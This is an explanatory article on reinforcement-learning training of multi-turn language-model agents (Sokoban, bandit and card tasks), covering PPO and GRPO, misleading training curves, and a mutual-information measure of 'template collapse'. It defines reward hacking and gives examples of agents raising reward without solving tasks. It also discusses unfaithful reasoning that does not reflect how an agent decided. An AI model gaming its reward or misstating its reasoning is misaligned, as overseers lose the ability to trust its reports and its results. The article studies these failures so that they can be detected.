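# Reward hacking and proxy collapse in multi-turn agent training: why training signals can keep moving while learning stalls

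## How agents are trained over many turns, and what the training curves measure

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Much of the work on language models applies this to single answers, with one prompt, one response and one reward. An agent instead takes an action, receives the result and acts again, often for many turns before the task succeeds or fails.

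People who train agents cannot observe learning directly, so they watch curves, such as the average reward or the size of the updates, and treat each one as a proxy for something they care about. A curve can keep looking healthy after it stops tracking what they care about. "Proxy collapse" is a convenient name for this, though not an established technical term.

### One episode of a box-pushing puzzle

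In Sokoban a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can push a box but never pull one, so a box shoved into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle is lost. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a system for training language-model agents, presented the puzzle to the model as text. In one of their grids, `#` is a wall, `_` is floor, `P` the player, `X` a box and `O` the target:

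```
######
##_P_#
##_X_#
##__O#
###__#
######
```

This grid is the agent's observation. The model then writes some reasoning, followed by an action in a separate pair of tags. An action here is one or more moves. The environment carries out the moves and returns a new grid and a reward, which completes one turn. A rollout is a complete attempt, with all its turns. Researchers call the model under training the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output, given the rollout so far.

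*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses a Sokoban reward that gives +1 for pushing a box onto a target and +10 for finishing the puzzle. It subtracts 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every action. Agents have up to five turns of two actions each. The grid above takes four moves to solve. Suppose the agent plays Down, Left in its first turn. Down pushes the box down one square and Left moves the player aside, so the turn scores −0.2. In the second turn it plays Down, Right, which brings the player alongside the box and then pushes the box onto the target. That turn scores 1 + 10 − 0.2 = 10.8, so the whole rollout scores 10.6. An agent that uses all ten actions without ever moving the box onto the target scores −1.0.

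This scheme does not score the reasoning, apart from a penalty of 0.1 for leaving out the required tags. In the *RAGEN* experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model solved this grid in three turns and earned the reward for the successful push, even though its reasoning referred to a "second box" and the grid has only one.

### From reward to update

A language model produces its output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the training algorithm can make any of those tokens more or less probable. The usual recipe is the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate as an average over the $N$ choices in a batch:

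$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $a_t$ is the token it chose in context $s_t$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more probable. The advantage $\hat A_t$ scales the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the step.

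An advantage is a reward minus a baseline. A score of 10.6 means little on its own, since nearly every attempt on an easy grid may score about that much. If training weighted updates by raw reward, it would make all of those attempts more likely, including the mediocre ones. Using the expected score on that prompt as the baseline removes the part of the reward that the attempts share and leaves a less noisy estimate of which ones to encourage.

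Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, proximal policy optimization or PPO, adds a brake. Rollouts are expensive, so one would like to take several update steps on the same batch, but doing this with the plain policy gradient often produces destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the rollout was sampled, and uses the objective

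$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops the objective from increasing once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more probable than it was at sampling. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty. The latter average was negative because training on one task left the policy far worse than random.

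PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come. For language models this is awkward. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and since the reward often arrives only at the last token, accurate predictions for all the earlier tokens are hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards with each other:

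$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of output $i$ receives the same advantage. Because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for the same prompt, GRPO often needs many samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The DeepSeekMath training run used 64. In agent training, each sample is a whole rollout, so training reinforces a wasted step in a winning episode along with the steps that won it.

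### The terms that do not depend on reward

Most recipes add up to two further terms. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)}\right].$$

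The KL penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model makes improbable. It is meant to stop the policy from drifting toward unusual outputs that a learned reward model scores too highly. PPO recipes commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss, so it does not alter the advantages. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the basic *RAGEN* runs. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty.

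The other addition is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, and paying for it discourages the policy from settling on one way of responding before it has tried others. In *RAGEN-2* the bonus had a coefficient of 0.001. Put together, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\right)\right]-\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda_H\,H(\pi_\theta).$$

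Rewards affect the gradient only through the advantage $A$. The task gradient comes from the advantage term, and the regularisation gradient comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Shuffling all the rewards would not change the regularisation gradient.

Training alternates between sampling rollouts from the current policy and updating the policy on them. In the main *RAGEN-2* experiments, each iteration drew 8 prompts, sampled 16 rollouts for each (128 in all), and then updated the parameters in batches of 32. Training ran for up to 400 iterations. Because the policy generates its own training data, the behaviors it learns early affect what it can learn from later.

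### One group worked by hand

Take a group of eight rollouts on one prompt, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise, and suppose that one of them succeeds. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.33$. GRPO gives the success an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ +2.65 and each failure (0 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ −0.38. The seven failures together weigh as much as the one success, so the advantages sum to zero. (Some formulas for the standard deviation divide by seven instead of eight. The advantages then come to +2.47 and −0.35, and nothing else changes.)

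Now suppose that all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Every advantage is then exactly zero. The same happens when all eight succeed. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the task gradient.

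If the recipe includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, those terms still have gradients on this prompt, so the parameters still move.

### What the curves measure

A typical training dashboard shows most of the following.

| Curve | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average score of the rollouts | Whether the agent completes more tasks |
| Reward variance | How much rewards differ among rollouts of one prompt | Whether skill or luck made the difference |
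| Entropy | How spread out the policy's token probabilities are | Whether responses change when the prompt changes |
| KL | How far the policy has moved from another model | Whether the move helped |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector | Its direction, and which term produced it |
| Response length | Tokens per rollout | Whether those tokens bear on the task |
| Format validity | Share of responses with the required tags | Whether the text between the tags makes sense |

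Mean reward comes closest to measuring the goal, but does so imperfectly. Under the Sokoban scheme, an agent that fails after ten moves scores −1.0 and one that fails after five scores −0.5, so a policy that learned only to make fewer moves would raise mean reward without solving more puzzles. Both RAGEN projects therefore also report a success rate on a fixed set of validation prompts, 512 per environment in the later project.

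Reward variance, which dashboards often plot as a standard deviation, is ambiguous in a different way. A value near zero can mean that the agent always succeeds or always fails, and only the mean reward distinguishes the two. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, documentation for software that trains diffusion models with a relative of GRPO, recommends tracking the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. It suggests that if more than about half the groups stay that way, the reward has saturated or the tasks are badly matched to the model's ability. This threshold is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result, but the reasoning behind it is the arithmetic of the eight equal rewards.

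Training curves labelled "KL" can measure either of two quantities. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines KL as the divergence from the reference model, which shows how far the policy has moved since training began. The KL curve in RLinf's *Training Metrics* compares the policy before and after an update, which shows how large the latest step was. Many small steps can add up to a large change, so the RLinf curve can stay flat while the policy moves far from where it started.

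Entropy is also hard to interpret because it may fall either when the agent stops exploring or when it learns the task and becomes confident. Steady entropy doesn't guarantee that training is going well, since entropy measures how varied the outputs are for a given input and doesn't compare outputs across inputs.

### Movement and improvement

The gradient norm is the curve most easily mistaken for evidence of learning. A norm above zero shows only that the parameters are changing. To first order, a parameter step $\Delta\theta$ changes the expected reward by $\nabla_\theta \mathbb E[R]\cdot\Delta\theta$. This product can be positive, negative or zero for a step of any given length, because it depends on the angle between the two vectors, which the norm does not measure.

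When all eight attempts in a group fail, the task gradient is zero but the regularisation gradient generally is not, so the policy can still be updated without any signal from comparing attempts. Such an update is not necessarily harmful, since an entropy bonus may make the policy varied enough to find a solution later. But a nonzero update shows only that the parameters changed, and it takes separate evidence to show whether the policy improved.

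The loss curve, which people trained in other branches of machine learning tend to check first, is also a poor measure of performance. In supervised learning, a falling loss on the training data usually means a better fit. In policy-gradient training, the loss is designed to give the right gradient for the policy that produced a batch of rollouts. After that policy is updated, the loss on the batch no longer tracks performance. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, states that "The loss function means nothing" and warns that it can fall towards minus infinity on a fixed batch while performance collapses.

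Curves like these can hide two failures. In template collapse, an agent's reasoning still varies between attempts at the same input but becomes much the same across different inputs, so the agent no longer responds to the particular task. In reward hacking, the agent earns more of the measured reward through behaviour that defeats the goal the reward was meant to represent.

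## What it means for an agent to ignore its input

An agent's reasoning depends on its input to the extent that the reasoning reveals which input produced it. Suppose a reader has eight Sokoban grids and an agent's reasoning about one of them, with the moves removed. The reader can probably pick out the right grid if the agent wrote that the box is directly below the player and the target is diagonally below the box, but can only guess if it wrote that Sokoban takes careful planning and that boxes get stuck in corners. *RAGEN-2* (Wang et al.) bases its definition of template collapse on this difference.

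### Variety within an input and variety across inputs

Let $X$ be everything in the model's context before it begins to reason at a given turn: the system prompt, the observations so far, and its own earlier reasoning and actions. Let $Z$ be the reasoning it then writes, excluding the action that follows. Because the policy samples tokens at random, $Z$ varies even when $X$ stays fixed. $Z$ should also vary when $X$ changes, and a useful definition of ignoring the input has to distinguish these two kinds of variation.

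Entropy measures variation in bits. A choice among $2^n$ equally likely phrases has an entropy of $n$ bits, so eight equally likely phrases give 3 bits and a phrase that never changes gives 0. The general formula is $H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of the reasoning $z$ when one pools the agent's reasoning over all inputs. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ applies the same formula to each input separately and averages the results. Any variety in the pool beyond that average must come from differences between inputs. This remainder is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$:

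$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X),\qquad I(X;Z)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right].$$

The fraction compares the probability of a piece of reasoning given the input that produced it with its overall probability. If the two are always equal, the logarithm is always zero, and the reasoning carries no information about the input. The entropy curves people watch during training track only one of the two terms, $H(Z\mid X)$.

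In a toy example, an agent has four equally likely inputs, and for each one it picks at random between two phrases that it uses for no other input. The choice between two phrases is 1 bit, so $H(Z\mid X)=1$. Across all inputs, the eight phrases are equally likely, so $H(Z)=3$. The mutual information is therefore $I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)=2$ bits, exactly enough to identify one of four inputs, as each phrase does.

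Now suppose training changes the agent so that it picks among all eight phrases at random, whatever the input. $H(Z\mid X)$ rises to 3 bits, $H(Z)$ stays at 3, and $I(X;Z)$ falls to 0. The measured entropy triples, which looks like healthy exploration, but the reasoning no longer depends on the input. Measuring the variety of the pooled text would not reveal the problem either, since the pool contains the same eight phrases as before.

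The identity also shows that extra randomness reduces input dependence when it raises $H(Z\mid X)$ by more than $H(Z)$. In the toy case, $H(Z)$ stays the same and $H(Z\mid X)$ rises by 2 bits, so mutual information falls by 2 bits. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its responses to a single prompt, but not for making responses to different prompts easier to tell apart. Wang and colleagues therefore think it plausible that a bonus raises $H(Z\mid X)$ by more than $H(Z)$.

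Since either term can be high or low, *RAGEN-2* distinguishes four regimes. Each of them has a version with four inputs:

| Regime | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | An agent with four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | high | high | Two phrases of its own for each input (1 bit and 2 bits) |
| Compressed reasoning | low | high | One phrase of its own for each input (0 bits and 2 bits) |
| Template collapse | high | low | Eight phrases shared by all inputs (3 bits and 0 bits) |
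| Low-entropy collapse | low | low | One phrase for everything (0 bits and 0 bits) |

Template collapse is the combination of high conditional entropy and low mutual information. Both are best judged against earlier checkpoints of the same run, because their values depend on the task and on how much the agent writes. Low-entropy collapse seems worse, but it is easier to detect because it shows up on the entropy curve.

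Wang and colleagues want diverse reasoning, and they describe compressed reasoning as faithful to the input but too deterministic. Determinism may not always be a fault, since an agent that has mastered small puzzles may have one good way of thinking about each grid.

### Scoring each trace under every prompt

Nobody can compute $I(X;Z)$ exactly for a language model, because $p(z)$ is an average over every input the agent might receive. But the model does give the probability of any text after any prompt, which is enough to estimate the mutual information from an ordinary training batch.

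Take a batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ reasoning traces for each. Feed every trace back through the model after every prompt in the batch, including the prompts that had nothing to do with it, and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. (Researchers call this teacher forcing: the model scores a fixed text instead of writing a new one.) This gives a table of scores,

$$L_{i,k,j}=\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j),$$

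where $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th trace that the agent wrote for prompt $i$, and $X_j$ is the prompt under which the model now scores it. Next, compare each trace's score under its own prompt with its score under an equal mixture of all the prompts:

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\Big(\underbrace{L_{i,k,i}}_{\text{matched}}-\underbrace{\log\frac1P\sum_{j}e^{L_{i,k,j}}}_{\text{marginal}}\Big).$$

The marginal term is a proxy for $\log p(z)$. The gap is large when a trace fits its own prompt much better than it fits the mixture, and zero when it fits every prompt equally well.

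The method gives the right answers on the toy agent. Before the collapse, each phrase has probability 1/2 under its own input and 0 under the other three, so its probability under the mixture is 1/8. The gap is $\log_2(1/2)-\log_2(1/8)=2$ bits. After the collapse, each phrase has probability 1/8 under every input and under the mixture, so the gap is 0.

The same table yields a statistic that is easier to interpret, the share of traces that score highest under the prompt that produced them. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the work, Wang, Gui and colleagues call this retrieval accuracy, treating each trace as a search query whose correct result is its source prompt. Under complete collapse, it falls to chance, which is $1/P$ for a batch of $P$ prompts, or 12.5% for 8 prompts and 1.56% for 64. An accuracy of 15% would therefore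 mean almost total collapse in the smaller batch, but would be nearly ten times chance in the larger one.

The procedure needs no second model or new rollouts, but it does take some computation. A batch with 8 prompts and 16 traces per prompt has 128 traces, and scoring each trace against all 8 prompts gives 1,024 scores. The rollouts supply only the 128 scores that match a trace with its own prompt, so the other 896 must be computed.

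Wang and colleagues also track several variants. One divides both terms by the trace length to give per-token values. Another divides the per-token gap by the standard deviation of the marginal scores, smoothed over training steps, which makes the curve steadier. In their experiments, this second variant correlated positively with task success, while entropy correlated slightly negatively. A looser form of retrieval accuracy counts a trace as correct if its source is among the top two, four or eight prompts. With a batch of eight prompts, every trace passes the top-eight version, so it provides no information.

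### Where the estimate stops tracking the quantity

The mixture always includes the trace's own prompt, so a trace's likelihood under the mixture is at least $1/P$ of its matched likelihood. The gap therefore cannot exceed $\log P$, which is 3 bits for 8 prompts and 6 bits for 64. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) analyses estimators of this form for machine learning in general. It shows that with exact likelihoods the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true mutual information, and that it must fall below the true value whenever that value exceeds $\log P$. There are far more than 64 possible Sokoban grids, so an agent that described every grid exactly would convey more information than a 64-prompt estimate could measure.

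The ceiling is also easy to reach. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, and each token is 5% more probable under the trace's own prompt than under any other. The trace is then $1.05^{100}\approx 131$ times as probable under its own prompt. With 8 prompts, the estimate is 2.93 bits out of a possible 3, and retrieval succeeds every time. If the margin had been 10% per token earlier in the run, the estimate would have been 3.00 bits, and retrieval would also have succeeded every time. The agent could have lost much of its input dependence between those two points while both curves barely moved.

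Poole and colleagues partly remedy this with an upper bound, which uses the same formula but averages over every prompt except the source. The upper bound is about 7.0 bits for the trace with the 5% margin and about 13.7 bits for the one with the 10% margin. The true value lies between the two bounds, so the lower bound underestimates it by at most the gap between them. *RAGEN-2* keeps the source prompt in the mixture, so its estimates are lower bounds. A reading near zero on a varied batch is therefore good evidence of collapse, but a reading near the ceiling is only weak evidence that the reasoning is as specific as it used to be.

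Trace length and batch composition can also distort the scores. If two traces carry the same information and one is half as long, the shorter one scores twice as high per token, so the per-token curve can rise just because the agent writes less. Retrieval also depends on which prompts share a batch. In a batch that mixed Sokoban with arithmetic, the word "push" would rule out half the candidates, but in a batch of nearly identical grids, even careful reasoning might not be traceable to its prompt.

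Later turns present a subtler problem because $X$ includes the agent's own earlier reasoning. A trace that repeats the previous turn's wording will fit its own context better than other contexts, even if the agent ignored the new grid. Wang and colleagues compute some variants on only the first turn and others on turns sampled from the whole rollout. First-turn scores avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether the agent responds to anything it observes later.

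The logged estimates of $H(Z)$, $H(Z\mid X)$ and $I(X;Z)$ always satisfy the identity because the third is defined as the first minus the second, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is accurate. Wang and colleagues caution that when the model that scores the traces differs from the policy that wrote them, the estimates measure how well the traces fit the prompts according to the scorer, and readers should not treat them as exact entropies or mutual information.

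### How much a template removes

Collapse need not be all or nothing. An agent might reason about the actual grid most of the time and now and then fall back on stock phrases. Suppose that it reasons as before with probability $1-a$, and with probability $a$ draws its reasoning from a fixed distribution $q$ of templates, whatever the input:

$$p_a(z\mid x)=(1-a)\,p(z\mid x)+a\,q(z).$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the mutual information after mixing, $I_a$, is then at most $(1-a)$ times the original:

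$$I_a(X;Z)\le(1-a)\,I(X;Z).$$

The proof starts from the fact that mutual information is an average KL divergence, between the agent's reasoning for one input and its reasoning pooled over all inputs. Mixing in templates adds the same $q$ to both sides of that comparison. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the corresponding mixture of divergences. For any input $x$ this gives

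$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_a(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_a\big)\le(1-a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p\big)+a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is zero, because a distribution does not diverge from itself, and averaging over inputs gives the result.

In the toy case, the agent's reasoning starts with 2 bits of information about the input. If half of the reasoning comes from templates, at most 1 bit can remain. Exactly 1 bit remains when the templates are new phrases, because a reader can recognise and ignore them. If the templates reuse the original eight phrases at random, only about 0.45 bits remain. The reader can no longer tell which phrases refer to the input and which the agent picked at random, so even the genuine ones become less informative.

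The fraction $a$ is how often the agent falls back on a template, not how much of its wording is stock. A trace that opens with three sentences of boilerplate but ends with an exact description of the grid still identifies the grid, so mutual information might not drop at all. The lemma takes the mixture as given, so it cannot explain why training would push a policy towards templates. *RAGEN-2* separately attributes that to weak reward signals.

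### Hard cases

Mutual information measures whether an agent's reasoning varies with its input, which can happen even when the agent makes no use of that input.

Reasoning can depend heavily on the input and still be useless or wrong. An agent that copies the whole grid into its reasoning and then plays Down, Left every time gets the highest possible score for input dependence, because its reasoning identifies the grid perfectly, even though it has done no thinking. An agent that consistently confuses left and right scores equally well, because "the target is on the left" identifies the grid just as well when it always means the right. Mutual information stays the same under any consistent relabelling of the reasoning, including one that makes every statement false.

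The opposite error, counting a competent agent as collapsed, is a more serious problem for the definition. Suppose an agent writes the same advice for every grid: find the box, find the target, walk round to the far side of the box and push. The advice is correct, and the agent may follow it competently, working out the particulars only when it chooses its moves. But the text has no mutual information with the input, so if the agent also paraphrases the advice in many ways, it fully meets the definition of template collapse.

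*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can work on a particular problem while writing generic text. It tested models that wrote filler, such as rows of dots or a count, where reasoning would normally go. One task was a small system of equations in which the model has to find an intermediate value before it can reach the answer. Kimi K2.5, given examples and told not to reason in words, produced the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Writing the dots helped even though a row of 25 dots is the same for every problem and so carries no information about which one the model is solving.

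The position of the filler mattered too. In the main experiments, filler improved accuracy only when it came between the question and the answer, not before the question. This fits the idea that the model uses the extra tokens to compute something about a question it has already read. The gains were sometimes small. On a task that required adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. The results show that generic text alone does not prove a model has ignored its input. However, the questions were short and had a single answer, so the results do not show that an agent could plan a long Sokoban solution while writing generic text.

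Whether an agent ignores its input depends on its actions, which $Z$ excludes by definition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning and behaviour can deteriorate separately. They cite earlier work in which an agent's plans converged on a few stock narratives while its actions remained effective, and they note that in some settings the reasoning deteriorated first. The agent that copies the grid and always plays Down, Left shows that the reverse is also possible.

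One could apply the same decomposition to actions, but a low value would be hard to interpret. A turn of two Sokoban moves has only 16 possible combinations, so it can carry at most 4 bits of information about the grid, and a good policy will choose the same moves for many different grids. A more direct test is to replace an observation and see whether the agent acts differently.

"Template collapse" is best understood as a description of what the agent writes. Concluding that the agent ignores the task also requires evidence that its actions have stopped responding to the input or that it succeeds less often.

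### Neighbouring problems with different symptoms

Researchers noticed long before *RAGEN-2* that training makes language models repetitive, but most of that work concerns a loss of variety among answers to the same input. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two models, Think and Instruct, through the stages of training after the base model and measured how much their answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. A score for this variety, based on sentence embeddings, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The estimated number of effectively different answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, and it was only 1.3 for sixteen attempts at each question in a set of school mathematics problems.

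In the decomposition, this is a fall in $H(Z\mid X)$, so it leads away from template collapse. A model that always solves a given problem the same way, but has a different solution for each problem, has compressed its reasoning while keeping its input dependence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found the largest losses of diversity on easier tasks with one dominant solution method, where a good model may need only one approach.

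In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) came closer to the idea of input dependence by measuring variety both within and across inputs. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised learning on example summaries and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity was the variety among each post's 16 summaries, averaged over posts. Cross-input diversity was the variety in a set of one summary per post.

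After RLHF, per-input diversity was much lower than after supervised learning alone, on measures of both wording and meaning, and cross-input diversity was slightly lower. Kirk and colleagues took the drop in cross-input diversity as evidence that RLHF models drift towards a particular style whatever the input. The reward model alone could not explain this drop, because cross-input diversity did not fall on either measure when they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

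Cross-input diversity corresponds to the pooled entropy $H(Z)$, which includes variety unrelated to the input, so it does not measure input dependence by itself. The toy agent's cross-input diversity, for example, is the same before and after the collapse, because one draw per input comes from the same eight phrases either way. Input dependence is better judged by how far cross-input diversity exceeds per-input diversity. In the results of Kirk and colleagues, per-input diversity fell further than cross-input diversity, so the gap between them grew. This comparison is rough, because their scores are not entropies and cannot strictly be subtracted, but the pattern looks more like compressed reasoning with a shared style than like template collapse.

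Entropy is also an unreliable measure of the variety that people usually care about. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes differences in wording from differences in approach in mathematical reasoning. An agent can express one plan in many ways, and $H(Z\mid X)$ counts the rewording as variety, which is how a template can coexist with high entropy in practice. Some training methods add a reward for variety, measured by likelihood, embedding distance or overlap between tokens, but varied responses to one prompt can all be generic.

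An agent can ignore its input even when it formats its output correctly. In some runs in *RAGEN-2*, the agent almost always put its reasoning and answers in the required tags, but mutual information was still low.

The last related problem is unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written explanation does not reflect what led to its decision. An agent might choose its moves out of habit and then write a detailed justification that refers to the exact position of the box. That reasoning would have high mutual information with the grid but still be unfaithful. Conversely, an agent that writes the same general procedure every time and follows it has faithful reasoning that does not depend on the input. Wang and colleagues point out that each explanation can remain consistent with itself while the whole set drifts towards templates, so checking explanations one at a time can miss the drift. Testing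 for faithfulness means finding out whether the reasoning affects the action, for instance by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the agent moves differently. The cross-scoring method cannot test this because it does not take the moves into account.

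## How collapse unfolds in training runs, and which measurements give warning

When an agent's training collapses, average reward is often one of the last measurements to show it. In several published runs, before average reward fell, attempts at the same task began to earn nearly identical rewards, or the agent's reasoning stopped depending on its input. But the order of these changes differs between tasks, and most of the early signs also appear in runs that are going well.

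### The same thought for different cards

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the problem in agents that see images, and called it thought collapse. In one task, a card game called 24 points, the agent looks at a picture of four cards and builds a formula that equals 24, writing one number or operator per step. The reward is 10 for a correct formula and -1 for an illegal step or a wrong formula. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on examples, and then trained it with PPO on the outcomes of its actions alone.

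The agent's thoughts soon lost their variety and stopped matching the cards. Two checkpoints produced the same thought (that the agent should append 10 to the formula) and the same action in different states of the game. After reinforcement learning, the agent's average return rose from −15.30 to −12.95, which on its own would suggest modest progress, but its win rate fell from 3.0% to 2.5%.

Doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not help, and a 13-billion-parameter model collapsed in a similar way. Collapse was rare in card games that take five steps or fewer, whereas a solution to 24 points can take more than ten steps. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which scores the final action and leaves the much longer reasoning unsupervised. Having a second model score each thought numerically raised returns somewhat but not the success rate. Having GPT-4o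 correct each thought and training the agent to imitate the corrections alongside PPO raised success to 17.5%, compared with 11.0% for imitation without reinforcement learning.

This result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the full method also ended hopeless games early and penalised repetition, and GPT-4o could run a program that found valid formulas. The short games were also easier.

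Thought collapse, as Wei and colleagues describe it, is closer to low-entropy collapse than to template collapse, because the thoughts lost variety as well as relevance. They did not measure mutual information. In their examples, the agent's actions failed along with its text, so the problem was not limited to generic writing.

### Reward variance and gradient spikes

The first account of the echo trap came a month later, in *RAGEN*. Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on three small tasks for up to 200 iterations, and a three-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, for 100. The small tasks were Sokoban; FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes; and a single-turn bandit task, where it chooses between two options called Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the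 time and otherwise nothing, so it is the better choice on average.

Before training, the model offered varied guesses about what the arms' names implied. In one output it linked Dragon with patience and strength, and in another it argued that Phoenix would probably give a higher reward. By step 150 the outputs were nearly identical. A typical one began "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and then picked Dragon without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues think training had amplified whichever phrasing happened to earn reward early on. A phrase that scores well becomes more common in the next batch, where it can score well again.

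They looked for warnings in the curves and found this order of events, with the reward figures taken from PPO runs:

| Task | Standard deviation of reward | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
| FrozenLake | Drops at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
| Sokoban | Drops near step 10 | Drops near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

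In the bandit task and FrozenLake, reward variance changed about 50 steps before the average reward began to fall. In Sokoban the two fell together, so the variance gave no warning. Gradient spikes came late everywhere, and Wang and colleagues found that recovery was unlikely once the spikes appeared. Both PPO and GRPO succeeded on WebShop without collapsing. GRPO was more stable than PPO on FrozenLake but collapsed earlier on Sokoban and the bandit task.

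In FrozenLake, the fall in reward variance may reflect success, since it came while performance was near its best. The bandit curve is harder to interpret because Dragon's payoff is random while Phoenix's is fixed at 0.15. The standard deviation is zero if all 16 attempts choose Phoenix, but its expected value is about 0.43 if all 16 choose Dragon, even though the behaviour is just as uniform. The low point at step 70 may therefore mark a period when the agent preferred Phoenix, before it moved to Dragon. That would explain why the average reward kept rising for another 50 steps.

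Some evidence suggests that low reward variance helps cause collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained on only the three quarters of prompts with the most varied rewards, PPO's collapse on FrozenLake was delayed from about step 100 to step 140, and with only half of the prompts it did not collapse.

The agents also stalled well short of what the model could learn. Even with the stabilised version of the method, their success rate on Sokoban was about 20%. The same kind of model reached 74.6% through supervised training on solutions found by a search program.

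### Input dependence and entropy

*RAGEN-2* added a measure of whether reasoning depends on the input. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, in seven environments, including web shopping, question answering with search, and programming. They compared PPO and GRPO with two variants of GRPO.

Their central observation is that, in runs without prompt filtering, retrieval accuracy (the share of reasoning traces that fit their own prompt better than any other) fell significantly before the success rate did. Conditional entropy stayed high throughout. Other versions of the mutual-information measure also declined, but they all use the same table of cross-scores, so their agreement adds little evidence. The measures held steady in runs with stronger KL or entropy regularisation, or with filtering.

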